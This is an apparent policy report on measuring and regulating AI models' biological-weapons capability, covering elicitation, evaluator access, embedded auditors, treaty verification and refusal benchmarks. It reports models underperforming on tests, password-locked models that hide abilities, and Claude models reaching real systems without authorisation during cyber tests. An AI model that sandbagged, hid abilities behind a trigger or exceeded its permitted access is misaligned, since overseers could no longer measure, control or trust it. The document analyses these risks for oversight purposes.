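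A model's measured capability also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. A model that gets a problem right 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of getting it right at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Counting the best of ten makes sense when the user can tell which answer is correct, as a programmer can by running the code. A novice who can't recognise a bad protocol gains much less from ten attempts, so the average score is a better measure in that case.

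### What this means for tests of biology

Tests of biological capability increasingly involve agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out a series of steps. In *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw on their own tests to argue that the meaning of a result depends on how testers define, design, run, score and document the test. Testers often don't state these choices, so a policymaker who sees only the score can't tell what it implies about risk.

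Suppose an agent has to complete six steps and fails at the second because a file is in the wrong format. Its score depends on how the tester runs and grades the test, even though the model and its knowledge stay the same. If the tester gives credit only for finishing, the agent scores zero. If each step counts equally, it scores one-sixth. If the tester also repairs the file and lets the agent continue, it may finish the other four steps and score five-sixths.

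Early guidance from METR (2024) distinguished "real" bottlenecks, which reflect a limit of the agent, from spurious ones, which come from the test itself and which the tester should correct for. A problem with the file format, for example, is spurious if a real user could fix it in a minute. Testers should make "a good-faith best effort" to overcome real bottlenecks on practice tasks, then let any remaining failures stand in the final test. To apply this to a weapons-related test, the tester must judge what the person using the agent could fix, which again depends on the actor named in the clause.

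The cost of scoring limits how many set-ups a tester can try. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for biology agents, prefers fully automatic scoring because testers can then run many models and check how sensitive the results are to the settings. It treats scoring by human experts as a last resort. Trials with people are even more expensive. Active Site could hardly have repeated its eight-week laboratory trial with a different harness, so its result measures one broad set-up, including the participants' four hours of training.

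Developers have started to disclose more about their settings. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which rates the Beam model's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited", specifies the highest reasoning effort, three attempts at each task and at most 65,536 output tokens per model call. These details are useful, but a limit per call doesn't fix the total budget, because an agent may call the model many times during one task. Under the Network's guidance, testers should also record whether safeguards were on and which company was running the model, because the same model can have materially different abilities when different companies run it.

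Researchers have no agreed figure for how much these choices matter in biology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, reports that in August 2026 a working group on biological evaluations still listed the effect of elicitation and harness design as a question to study (NTI, 2026). Models may also recognise tests or underperform on them, which weakens the evidence from a test that finds no dangerous capability.

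### Whose effort should count

The Network defines elicitation as bringing out a model's abilities to the level relevant to what the test is meant to measure, which does not always mean getting the highest possible score. For a capability clause, someone has to choose the level. A tester could imitate an ordinary user, imitate a skilled attacker, or try to get the best result anyone could achieve.

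Testing as an ordinary user suits a clause about novices, because it measures the help that most people would get. It is also the cheapest option, and it doesn't penalise a developer for results that only its own engineers could produce. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) give another reason to test the product itself. Drawing on experience at Microsoft, they argue in *The Illusion of Evaluation* that results from a defined harness don't necessarily apply to a deployed product, which has its own tools, permissions and safeguards.

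Ordinary users can be better equipped than the tester. ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming assistant Codex already use the two features that raised Astra's score, so the Standard harness gave the model less support than a customer would have. However, a person trying to make a weapon is unlikely to behave like an average customer. One skilled person could also build a good set-up and give it to many beginners.

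The argument for having testers imitate a skilled attacker is that weapons rules exist because of attackers. The EU Code of Practice takes roughly this approach, since it expects testers to elicit as much from a model as realistic misusers could. But it is hard to judge what such a person could do. If a model scores 30% with $100 of computing per task and 45% with $10,000, and the legal limit is 40%, then whether it can be lawfully released depends on a guess about the attacker's budget. Biological attacks have been too rare to inform that guess.

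If a definition names the actor, the tester has less to guess about how much elicitation to use. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes Meta's two levels for chemical and biological risk, which separate people of low and moderate skill from highly skilled ones. A tester could use modest elicitation for the first level and much more for the second, but then a single set of scores can't serve both.

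The argument for using the best achievable result as the standard is strongest for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't withdraw them, and anyone may spend years improving the model. OpenAI used a similar standard before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model for biology and for cybersecurity to estimate the worst that a capable attacker could achieve by doing the same. They compared the fine-tuned versions with OpenAI's o3 and with other developers' open-weight models.

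The fine-tuned versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High level in both fields. gpt-oss might have added slightly to the biological abilities of existing open-weight models, but OpenAI concluded that the advance was not substantial. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The study is better evidence than a test of the unmodified model, because it examined what a determined attacker might do after the release. Its result is still a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, since it shows only what one well-resourced team could do with the methods of mid-2025. OpenAI also had an interest in the result. The comparison with other open-weight models uses a baseline that changes as new models are released, and gpt-oss is now part of it. Meta's report on its Code World Model lists gpt-oss-120b among the models against which Meta judged its own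 release.

A prohibition based on the best achievable result would have two further problems. A developer could never prove compliance, because a tester could always try another set-up. Enough further training may also add the knowledge to the model instead of revealing it. If someone fine-tunes a model on the documents its developer filtered out, the score partly measures the documents, and an attacker who already has them needs the model less. Even this standard would therefore need a limit on what the tester may add.

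The skilled attacker seems the most defensible standard for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can tighten its safeguards if the guess proves too low. Publishing the weights removes that option, which justifies a worst-case study first. In either case the clause would need an operational version, for example:

> A model exceeds the limit if it averages more than 40% on the designated test, over three attempts per task, with any harness on the published list and up to 50 million tokens per task.

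ARC Prize does something similar for puzzles. It publishes each model's reasoning level and token limit in its policy and labels every result with the harness used. A developer could check before release whether its model complies with the specimen. But a model can comply and still score far above 40% with a harness that isn't on the list, so an official would have to keep the list up to date.

### When a model improves after release

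Better test set-ups can appear after a model is released. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) reported that the same released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public puzzles with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed histories. OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer the higher figure, but ARC Prize later added a harness with the same two features.

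New tools could have a similar effect in biology. Scientists use specialised software, some of it based on AI, to design and analyse biological molecules, and much of it takes expertise to operate. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents and found that they could manage initial interactions with such software, which could lower the expertise a user needs. The result doesn't show that agents can complete a dangerous project, and the paper calls for targeted testing of what they can design. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists choosing a tool, troubleshooting it and interpreting its output among the ways an agent might help, in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026).

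A new tool may also help people who don't use the model, which raises the baseline. Suppose the limit is an uplift of 10 percentage points:

| | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| After a new biological tool appears | 20% | 35% | 15 points |

The model now exceeds the limit although its developer has changed nothing.

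A law could require compliance only at the date of release. Developers would then know whether their model was lawful, but it would stay lawful even if it later gave the forbidden help. A continuing duty would cover such cases by requiring a new test whenever a relevant tool or harness appeared. If a hosted model failed, its developer could add safeguards, remove access to the tool or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model could do none of this for copies on other people's computers.

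For those models, the law could require a safety margin at release. If the true limit is a score of 40% and testers expect later set-ups to multiply scores by 1.5, the release limit would be about 27%. If they expect a gain as large as GPT-5.6 Sol's on the puzzles, it would be about 14%. The choice between these figures could decide whether many useful models are lawful, and there is little biological evidence to base it on. Developers could also reasonably object to a limit based on improvements that may never happen.

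## Who may test the model, and with what access

A statute can specify the harness, the token budget and the number of attempts, but a regulator still needs access to the model. The leading developers run their models on their own servers and decide what outsiders may do with them. An official using the public chatbot cannot switch off its filters or train it further, and so could not run most of the tests that a capability clause requires.

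### What each level of access can answer

| Access to the model | What a tester can find out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | What the public can get, and how well the safeguards hold | Whether the weights contain more than the filters let through |
| Queries to a version without safeguards | What the model can do if the safeguards fail | Whether further training would bring out more |
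| Fine-tuning | Whether missing or suppressed knowledge returns, and how fast | Results that depend on tools or methods the developer doesn't offer |
| Full weights | All of the above with the tester's own software and budget, plus the model's internal workings | Whether the developer has other models, and what people would do with the answers |

Ordinary queries may be enough to test a model under a clause about the deployed system, provided the tester can send enough of them to try many ways around the filters. Under a clause like the one in Executive Order 14110, which counted abilities that safeguards were meant to block, the tester needs a version of the model without those safeguards.

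Fine-tuning can distinguish a model that never learned a subject from one whose developer suppressed that knowledge, because O'Brien and colleagues found that suppressed knowledge comes back much sooner than new knowledge is learned. A developer can run the fine-tuning for the tester without sharing the weights, but the developer would then see the tester's documents.

Testers also ask for the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It can show that the model had identified the exercise as a test, or that it reached a right answer by cheating. Testers who don't hold the weights also have to rely on the developer's assurance that they are testing the version it will release.

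Access to documents and access to the model let outsiders check different things. An outsider who reads internal reports, test logs and training records, and interviews staff, can learn how a company ran its tests and whether it followed its own policy, but can't check a score by repeating the test. A tester with the model but no documents can repeat the test, but won't learn whether the company's own scientists got a worse result.

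### Why weapons tests are hard to share

A good question about making a weapon identifies a step where beginners fail, and the answer key explains how to get past it. Test-writers therefore keep the most informative questions private. They would have to anyway, because a model trained on the questions can score well from memory. But this secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions are good.

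Software can mark a multiple-choice test, but marking a long plan takes a specialist. Few people have worked on the relevant problems, and many of them are in government laboratories. The same few people may therefore end up writing the test, marking it and advising the companies whose models take it.

Secrecy laws make it even harder to test a model's nuclear knowledge. Under American law, a developer's staff may need a security clearance to see the questions, the correct answers or even the reasons for a result. The US National Nuclear Security Administration and Anthropic partly avoided this problem. The agency examined Claude for nuclear risks and gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which the company used to build a filter that separates dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones. In early tests on artificial conversations, the filter sorted about 96% correctly. This arrangement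 let the agency keep its weapons designers' knowledge and Anthropic keep the model's weights. However, it produced a safeguard, and the company could not use the same method to measure how close its model is to a legal limit.

The developer keeps the model's weights secret and can't recall a copy once it leaks. If a government laboratory runs the test on its own machines, the developer depends on that laboratory's security. If the laboratory instead sends its secret test questions to the developer, the questions may end up in the developer's logs.

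Under a prohibition, this secrecy would also cause trouble in court. A company forced to withdraw a product that failed a secret test would demand to see the questions, and the regulator would have good reason to refuse. A judge might let cleared experts review the questions on the company's behalf, but the company's own engineers, who know the model best, could not check whether the test was fair.

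### Legal rights of access

The European Commission has the clearest legal right to test a model. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through an API (an interface that lets software query the model) or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

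Article 92 doesn't mention weights, fine-tuning or a version without safeguards. "Other technical means" could cover all three, but a provider might argue that ordinary API access satisfies the Commission's request. In a weapons test, the outcome of that dispute would determine whether the Commission could measure what the model is capable of or only what its filters let through.

The written commitments of signatories to the EU Code of Practice go further. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators, whom they choose themselves, test their most powerful models. They also agree to give some evaluators free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The second exemption could apply often in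 biological and nuclear testing, where qualified people are scarce.

In the United States and Britain, government institutes test models under voluntary agreements with the companies. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes the first model they evaluated jointly, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested both its abilities and its safeguards before its release, and published the results in November 2024. The model did worse than human experts on biology research questions, but beat them in some cases when it had bioinformatics tools. It also gave "answers that should have been prevented" when testers used known tricks to get past its refusals.

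American legislators have mostly turned to auditors. Illinois SB 315 does so for developers of the most capable models. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence. California's SB 813, also from 2025, would have the state recognise private bodies that certify models, and its original version gave certified developers some protection against injury lawsuits.

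A duty to undergo an audit doesn't necessarily give anyone a right to test the model. An auditor who has to confirm that a company followed its published framework can do so using only records and interviews. If, according to the framework, the company measured uplift and found little, the auditor can confirm that a measurement took place. She would need access to the model to check whether the result was right, and an audit law has to grant that access explicitly.

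Congress has not yet settled who may test models, or with what access. The FRONTIER Act as introduced includes independent audits. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Lau, Frame and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Trahan was reworking the bill to include new audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, which is a different concern from weapons knowledge. Crowell & Moring also describe a proposal from Senator Mark Warner for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead a process for testing and verifying models.

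### Access by invitation

Companies offered much more access in the autumn of 2026 than any American law required. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised a similar arrangement. Later that month, companies pledged in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

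Anthropic announced the first detailed arrangement on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six people from METR received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without Anthropic's approval. The company can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

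Model architecture is sensitive because METR also works with Anthropic's competitors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR staff on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels, and at the strictest levels its researchers refer to unreleased models only by code name.

SecureBio, the evaluator with the most relevant expertise for biological weapons, has much less freedom than METR. Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, and METR is the only one in the top tier. UA.News places SecureBio in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Some restriction is reasonable when a report might contain dangerous biology, but requiring permission also lets the company hold back findings that are merely embarrassing.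 Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, which shows that Anthropic could restrict dangerous information without also being able to block embarrassing findings.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't ask its examiners to leave. In September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. The announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

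The funding of Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab raises a similar question. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times reports £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies could supply two-thirds of the total. Google DeepMind will also seek to provide trusted access to its leading Gemini models. Such access lets a scientist use a model for research, but does not by itself give them the right to remove its safeguards and publish a bad result.

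### What METR could check

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report show how much an outside review depends on the terms of access. The reviews cover misaligned models and the automation of AI research, not biological or chemical weapons, but a reviewer of a weapons assessment would face the same limits on access.

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. They could judge whether its conclusions followed from its evidence, but they could not repeat a test or find out what it had left out. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR made only minor wording changes, clarifications and some improvements to methodology, none of which altered a conclusion.

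METR had much more access for the two documents it published on 5 November. Over about eleven weeks, Anthropic gave it internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

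Some of the most telling evidence came from comparing the public and private versions of a report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall. Nobody could have discovered this by querying Claude, even with its safeguards removed.

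Outside readers cannot repeat METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster. The same defence would apply to a biological assessment, probably with better reason, because the details could help an attacker.

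The public therefore has to trust the evaluator. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR lives on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it still depends on companies to cooperate and to supply access and computing credits. In an earlier pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that, in return, any company could have dropped out silently. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its assessment.

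A regulator would need those comparisons, and could not let a developer withdraw from them when the results looked bad. Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, had also been slow to use its powers. Zvi noted in August that it could request an external review of the Risk Report and had not done so.

### The risks of testing

Testers often remove a model's safeguards and then encourage it to do something dangerous, and in computer security this has already gone wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. One evaluation partner built all four tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without their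 usual cyber safeguards.

Anthropic found three of the cases by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth until August, when it was assembling transcripts to share with METR, so preparing for outside scrutiny helped uncover it. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the real internet during the institute's own testing.

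After these incidents Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber evaluations. It now requires outside evaluators to check that the test environment is secure before they start, state the permitted targets and network limits in the prompt, and monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*. If a law required an outside test before release, a halt like this would delay every new model unless the law also included a rule for releasing untested models.

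A written biology test is less likely to lead to a computer break-in, but a test that shows a model can explain how to make a weapon also produces that explanation, which someone then has to store or destroy. Each extra evaluator with access to an unfiltered model adds another place from which the model or its answers could leak.

### An agreement between two rival states

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will run a model that more than doubles a novice's chance of making a biological weapon. Neither trusts the other's regulator, so each wants to inspect the other's models. In each inspection, the host owns the model and the inspector brings the test.

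| What the inspector needs to know | Why one side would refuse | Possible substitute | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models exist | The host would expose military projects | Declarations, plus checks on large data centres | Proposed |
| Whether the tested model is the one in use | The host won't hand over the weights | A digital fingerprint of the weights, with spot checks | Fingerprints are routine; proofs exist for smaller models |
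| What the model can do | The host won't show the weights, or the inspector the questions | A sealed computer that holds both | Small pilots with harmless material |
| Whether training would bring out more | The inspector's training documents are dangerous too | Fine-tuning inside the sealed computer | Proposed |

The inspector's need for secrecy is as hard to accommodate as the host's. A rival who sees exam questions written by a country's weapons scientists can learn what those scientists know and which steps they consider difficult. An international inspectorate wouldn't remove the problem, because its staff would come from many countries, some of which might want the information.

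Nuclear negotiators have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead before the host dismantles it, but the radiation measurements that would confirm this also reveal the warhead's design. Engineers therefore put an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. A computer in a closed box analyses the measurements and shows only a green or a red light, for example to indicate whether the object contains more than an agreed mass of plutonium. In 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated such a system to Russian visitors on a classified plutonium component. Britain and Norway later developed one together.

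Both sides have to trust the box. The inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green, and the host fears that it secretly records the measurements. One remedy is to build ten identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. If the host has rigged one box, there is only a 10% chance that the inspector uses it, and if the host has rigged all ten, taking any of them apart may expose the rigging.

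Physicists at Princeton proposed a method in 2014 that never records the secret at all. The inspector compares a suspect object with a trusted warhead by firing neutrons through each into a bank of detectors. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector. The host secretly preloads that detector with a count of 700, so a genuine warhead brings it to 1,000:

preload + neutrons through the object = 700 + 300 = 1,000

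The host preloads every detector so that a genuine warhead always gives 1,000, apart from random variation. The inspector sees the same number everywhere and learns nothing about the design. A fake that lets 500 neutrons through gives 1,200. To keep the host from preloading the detectors to suit a fake, the host has to prepare two sets, and the inspector decides at random which goes with the trusted warhead and which with the suspect object. A host that cheats goes undetected half the time in one round, and (1/2)⁵, or about 3% of the time, in five. In 2016 the physicists showed that the comparison works, using arrangements of metal cubes in place of warheads.

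The AI version of the box is a sealed computer. The host loads encrypted weights, and the inspector loads encrypted questions. The chip decrypts both only inside a protected area and releases only the result. Commercial chips already offer this feature, known as confidential computing. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has run a small pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute, using a public model and harmless data as stand-ins.

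The two sides would have to agree on how much the result may reveal. On a test with 322 questions, like the Virology Capabilities Test, a pass or fail verdict gives the inspector one bit of information. A total score gives at most log₂(323), or about 8.3 bits. A list of which answers were right could give up to 322 bits and would show which questions the rival's model can answer. But METR found cheating by reading records of individual attempts, and such records also show a broken file or a faulty test harness, so limiting what the sealed computer reveals makes it harder to notice that the test failed to work.

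If confidential testing works as intended, it can show that the model with a certain fingerprint scored below the limit on questions fixed beforehand, in one particular set-up, but not that the model would stay below the limit in a better set-up. The warhead method also doesn't address the most obvious way to cheat, which is to substitute a weak model. A host that wants credit for dismantling a warhead must present something that resembles one, which is difficult to fake, whereas any weak model can produce the low score needed to pass a capability test.

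The host could also train a strong model to fail weapons questions unless the prompt contains a secret password. Researchers have built harmless models of this kind and found that fine-tuning on a few good examples often restores the hidden ability. The inspector would therefore want to fine-tune the model inside the sealed computer as well as question it.

To catch a swap after the test, the inspector could pick outputs at random from the host's logs and have the sealed computer check that the fingerprinted model produced them. If a fraction f of the outputs came from some other model, the chance that n checks catch at least one is:

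chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 1%, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one affected output. A cryptographic proof could serve the same purpose without a sealed computer. In 2024 researchers generated such a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, which is still far too slow to cover everything a leading model writes. Neither method can check outputs that the host keeps out of the logs.

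Sealed computers are also weakest when the owner is the adversary. In October 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines and less than $1,000 of equipment extracted secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, which let them forge the certificates used to verify Nvidia's protected chips. Ordinary customers can rely on a data centre's guards to prevent this, but in an inspection the guards work for the host. It might be better for the two states to use a guarded room on neutral ground, with an isolated computer that both have examined and an agreement to destroy its drives afterwards. That would be closer to warhead practice, though the host would still have to let its weights leave the country.

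Hidden models are the biggest gap. Making a warhead takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments can track, while a copy of a model fits on a few drives. The agreement limits the help that a model of any size may give with a weapon. Inspectors might reasonably expect to know about the largest models, because training one takes a large data centre that is hard to conceal. But if a small model could eventually give the same help, a state could run it on a few ordinary servers that no inspector has a reason to visit.

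## Clauses that need less measurement

Lawmakers have based duties on computing power partly because the largest training runs are hard to hide. A developer can count the computing power it uses without knowing what its model can do. Drafters can also replace an uplift trial with a fixed test score, a comparison with an earlier model or a count of refusals. All of these are cheaper than a trial, but each misses something a trial might find.

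### Computing power

A developer can estimate the computing power for a language model before training it, using a standard approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", which brings it under the rules on systemic risk. The *Deep Ignorance* models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, which implies about 2.3 × 10²² operations per model. The EU threshold is more than 400 times higher.

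A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The model is then presumed to present systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the provider argue that the model "exceptionally" does not, but the provider has to prove it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new reasons.

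California's SB 53 offers no such rebuttal, since its threshold of 10²⁶ operations is part of the definition of a frontier model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports criticism that this creates a "regulatory cliff", giving companies a reason to stop just below the threshold. It also states that no current model has reached 10²⁶, whereas Epoch AI's estimates put some models, such as xAI's Grok 4, well above it. Companies rarely publish how many operations they used, so outsiders can disagree even about this measurement.

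A presumption based on training computation quickly settles who has to do the paperwork, but it is a poor guide to weapons knowledge, because a model can become more capable without more of it. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers or written reasoning of a larger one. A distilled model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of the EU's threshold. The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 included models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks, for example because of their reach or the software built around them.

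Better training methods cause the same problem more slowly. If they halve the computation needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with less than 10²⁵ in about three years and four months.

Most of the pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ within a few years. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to spare local companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that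 the Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026.

Raising the line makes sense if the aim is to regulate only the most advanced models of the day, but a weapons clause would have to lower it as training became more efficient, because the amount of help a novice needs does not rise when the best models improve. The lower line would cover more and more harmless models.

### A named test with a fixed score

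A clause could instead name a test, a procedure and a maximum score. Both sides would know the limit in advance, and nobody could quietly reinterpret it. That would be an improvement on most company policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 company policies, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of the thresholds used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

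The AI company xAI came closest to setting a fixed score, then moved away from it. Its February draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025) listed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with a placeholder threshold of "X% (e.g. 15%)". That figure was below the expert average, and the best language models already scored 35.4%.

By December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) still named VCT and other public tests but gave no maximum score for them. Its only numerical limit for weapons concerned refusals. Before release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. The current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June and has no named weapons test or numerical limit. The company "may utilize" benchmarks and makes an overall judgement. xAI can therefore replace a bad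 test, but outsiders can no longer predict which result would stop a release.

A fixed score also goes out of date. A 15% limit on VCT would have ruled out every recent leading model, while a 60% limit would have allowed Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 57.4%. Either limit would be a guess, because nobody knows how a VCT score translates into a novice's success.

Another risk is that developers will train to the test, though under a prohibition they would want to lower the score rather than raise it. If a test covers 20 topics in virology and a model knows 200, a developer could remove the model's knowledge of those 20 and pass, although the model would still help with the other 180. This could happen without bad faith, since engineers naturally fix the failures they can see. A regulator could draw each test from a large private pool of questions, but then developers could not check their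 own compliance, which was the main attraction of a fixed score.

### Comparison with a model already judged safe

The EU Code has a shortcut for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer must show that:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question
- the new model scores no higher on light benchmarks of general ability and of the specific risk, apart from a negligible margin of error
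- no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards would materially increase the risk

If a model qualifies, its developer doesn't need an outside evaluation before release or have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, need not publish summaries of its safety documents. This saves a lot of work when a company releases a cheaper version of an existing product.

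The developer must know the reference model thoroughly, so it is usually one of the developer's own. This makes it hard for a company to justify a release by comparing its model to a careless rival's. But a model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having passed the Code's assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer could therefore compare new models to one that nobody had tested to the Code's standard.

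On a 322-question test, two models that score near 50% can differ by almost 8 points by chance if their errors are independent. Asking both models the same questions reduces this difference, but probably not to a "negligible" margin. The Code also lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. These increases could add up if each new model served as the reference for the next. The Code partly guards against this by requiring any reference model released since July 2025 to have completed a full assessment. A clause could prevent it entirely by requiring every comparison to use the same original model.

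If a reference loses its status as safe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. That period is reasonable for a hosted model, but it would give people six months to download an open-weight model that nobody had fully assessed.

### What the deployed system will answer

A refusal rule limits what the public can get from a model, regardless of what the model knows. The tester sends the system a set of dangerous requests and counts how many it answers. This test requires no volunteers or laboratories, and the developer can keep a model that is useful for biology.

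In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) built such a test at SecureBio. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 requests. The system should refuse 398 of them for ordinary users: 249 about catastrophic harm and 149 about legitimate research that someone could misuse. It should answer the other 144, which are harmless, though some are close to the boundary. The researchers put each request to 52 models ten times, and three other language models voted on whether each answer contained what the user had asked for.

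| Model | Correctly refused | Second run, 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | Not repeated |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b (best open-weight model) | 47.1% | Not repeated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | Not repeated |

Three of the four repeated results changed by 12 to 28 points within weeks. A certificate of compliance could be wrong a month after the regulator issued it, so a refusal rule needs repeated testing. Repeating the test takes few resources, and developers have started to report their own results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a refusal score of 64.6%, the second highest among the 13 models it compared.

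The choice of requests can decide the result. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) applied the framework with the 1-in-20 limit, yet on BioTIER the same model answered about 1 dangerous request in 5, and later nearly 1 in 3. xAI's internal test used different questions, so this doesn't prove that xAI broke its own rule. A statute with a refusal rate would therefore also have to specify who writes the requests.

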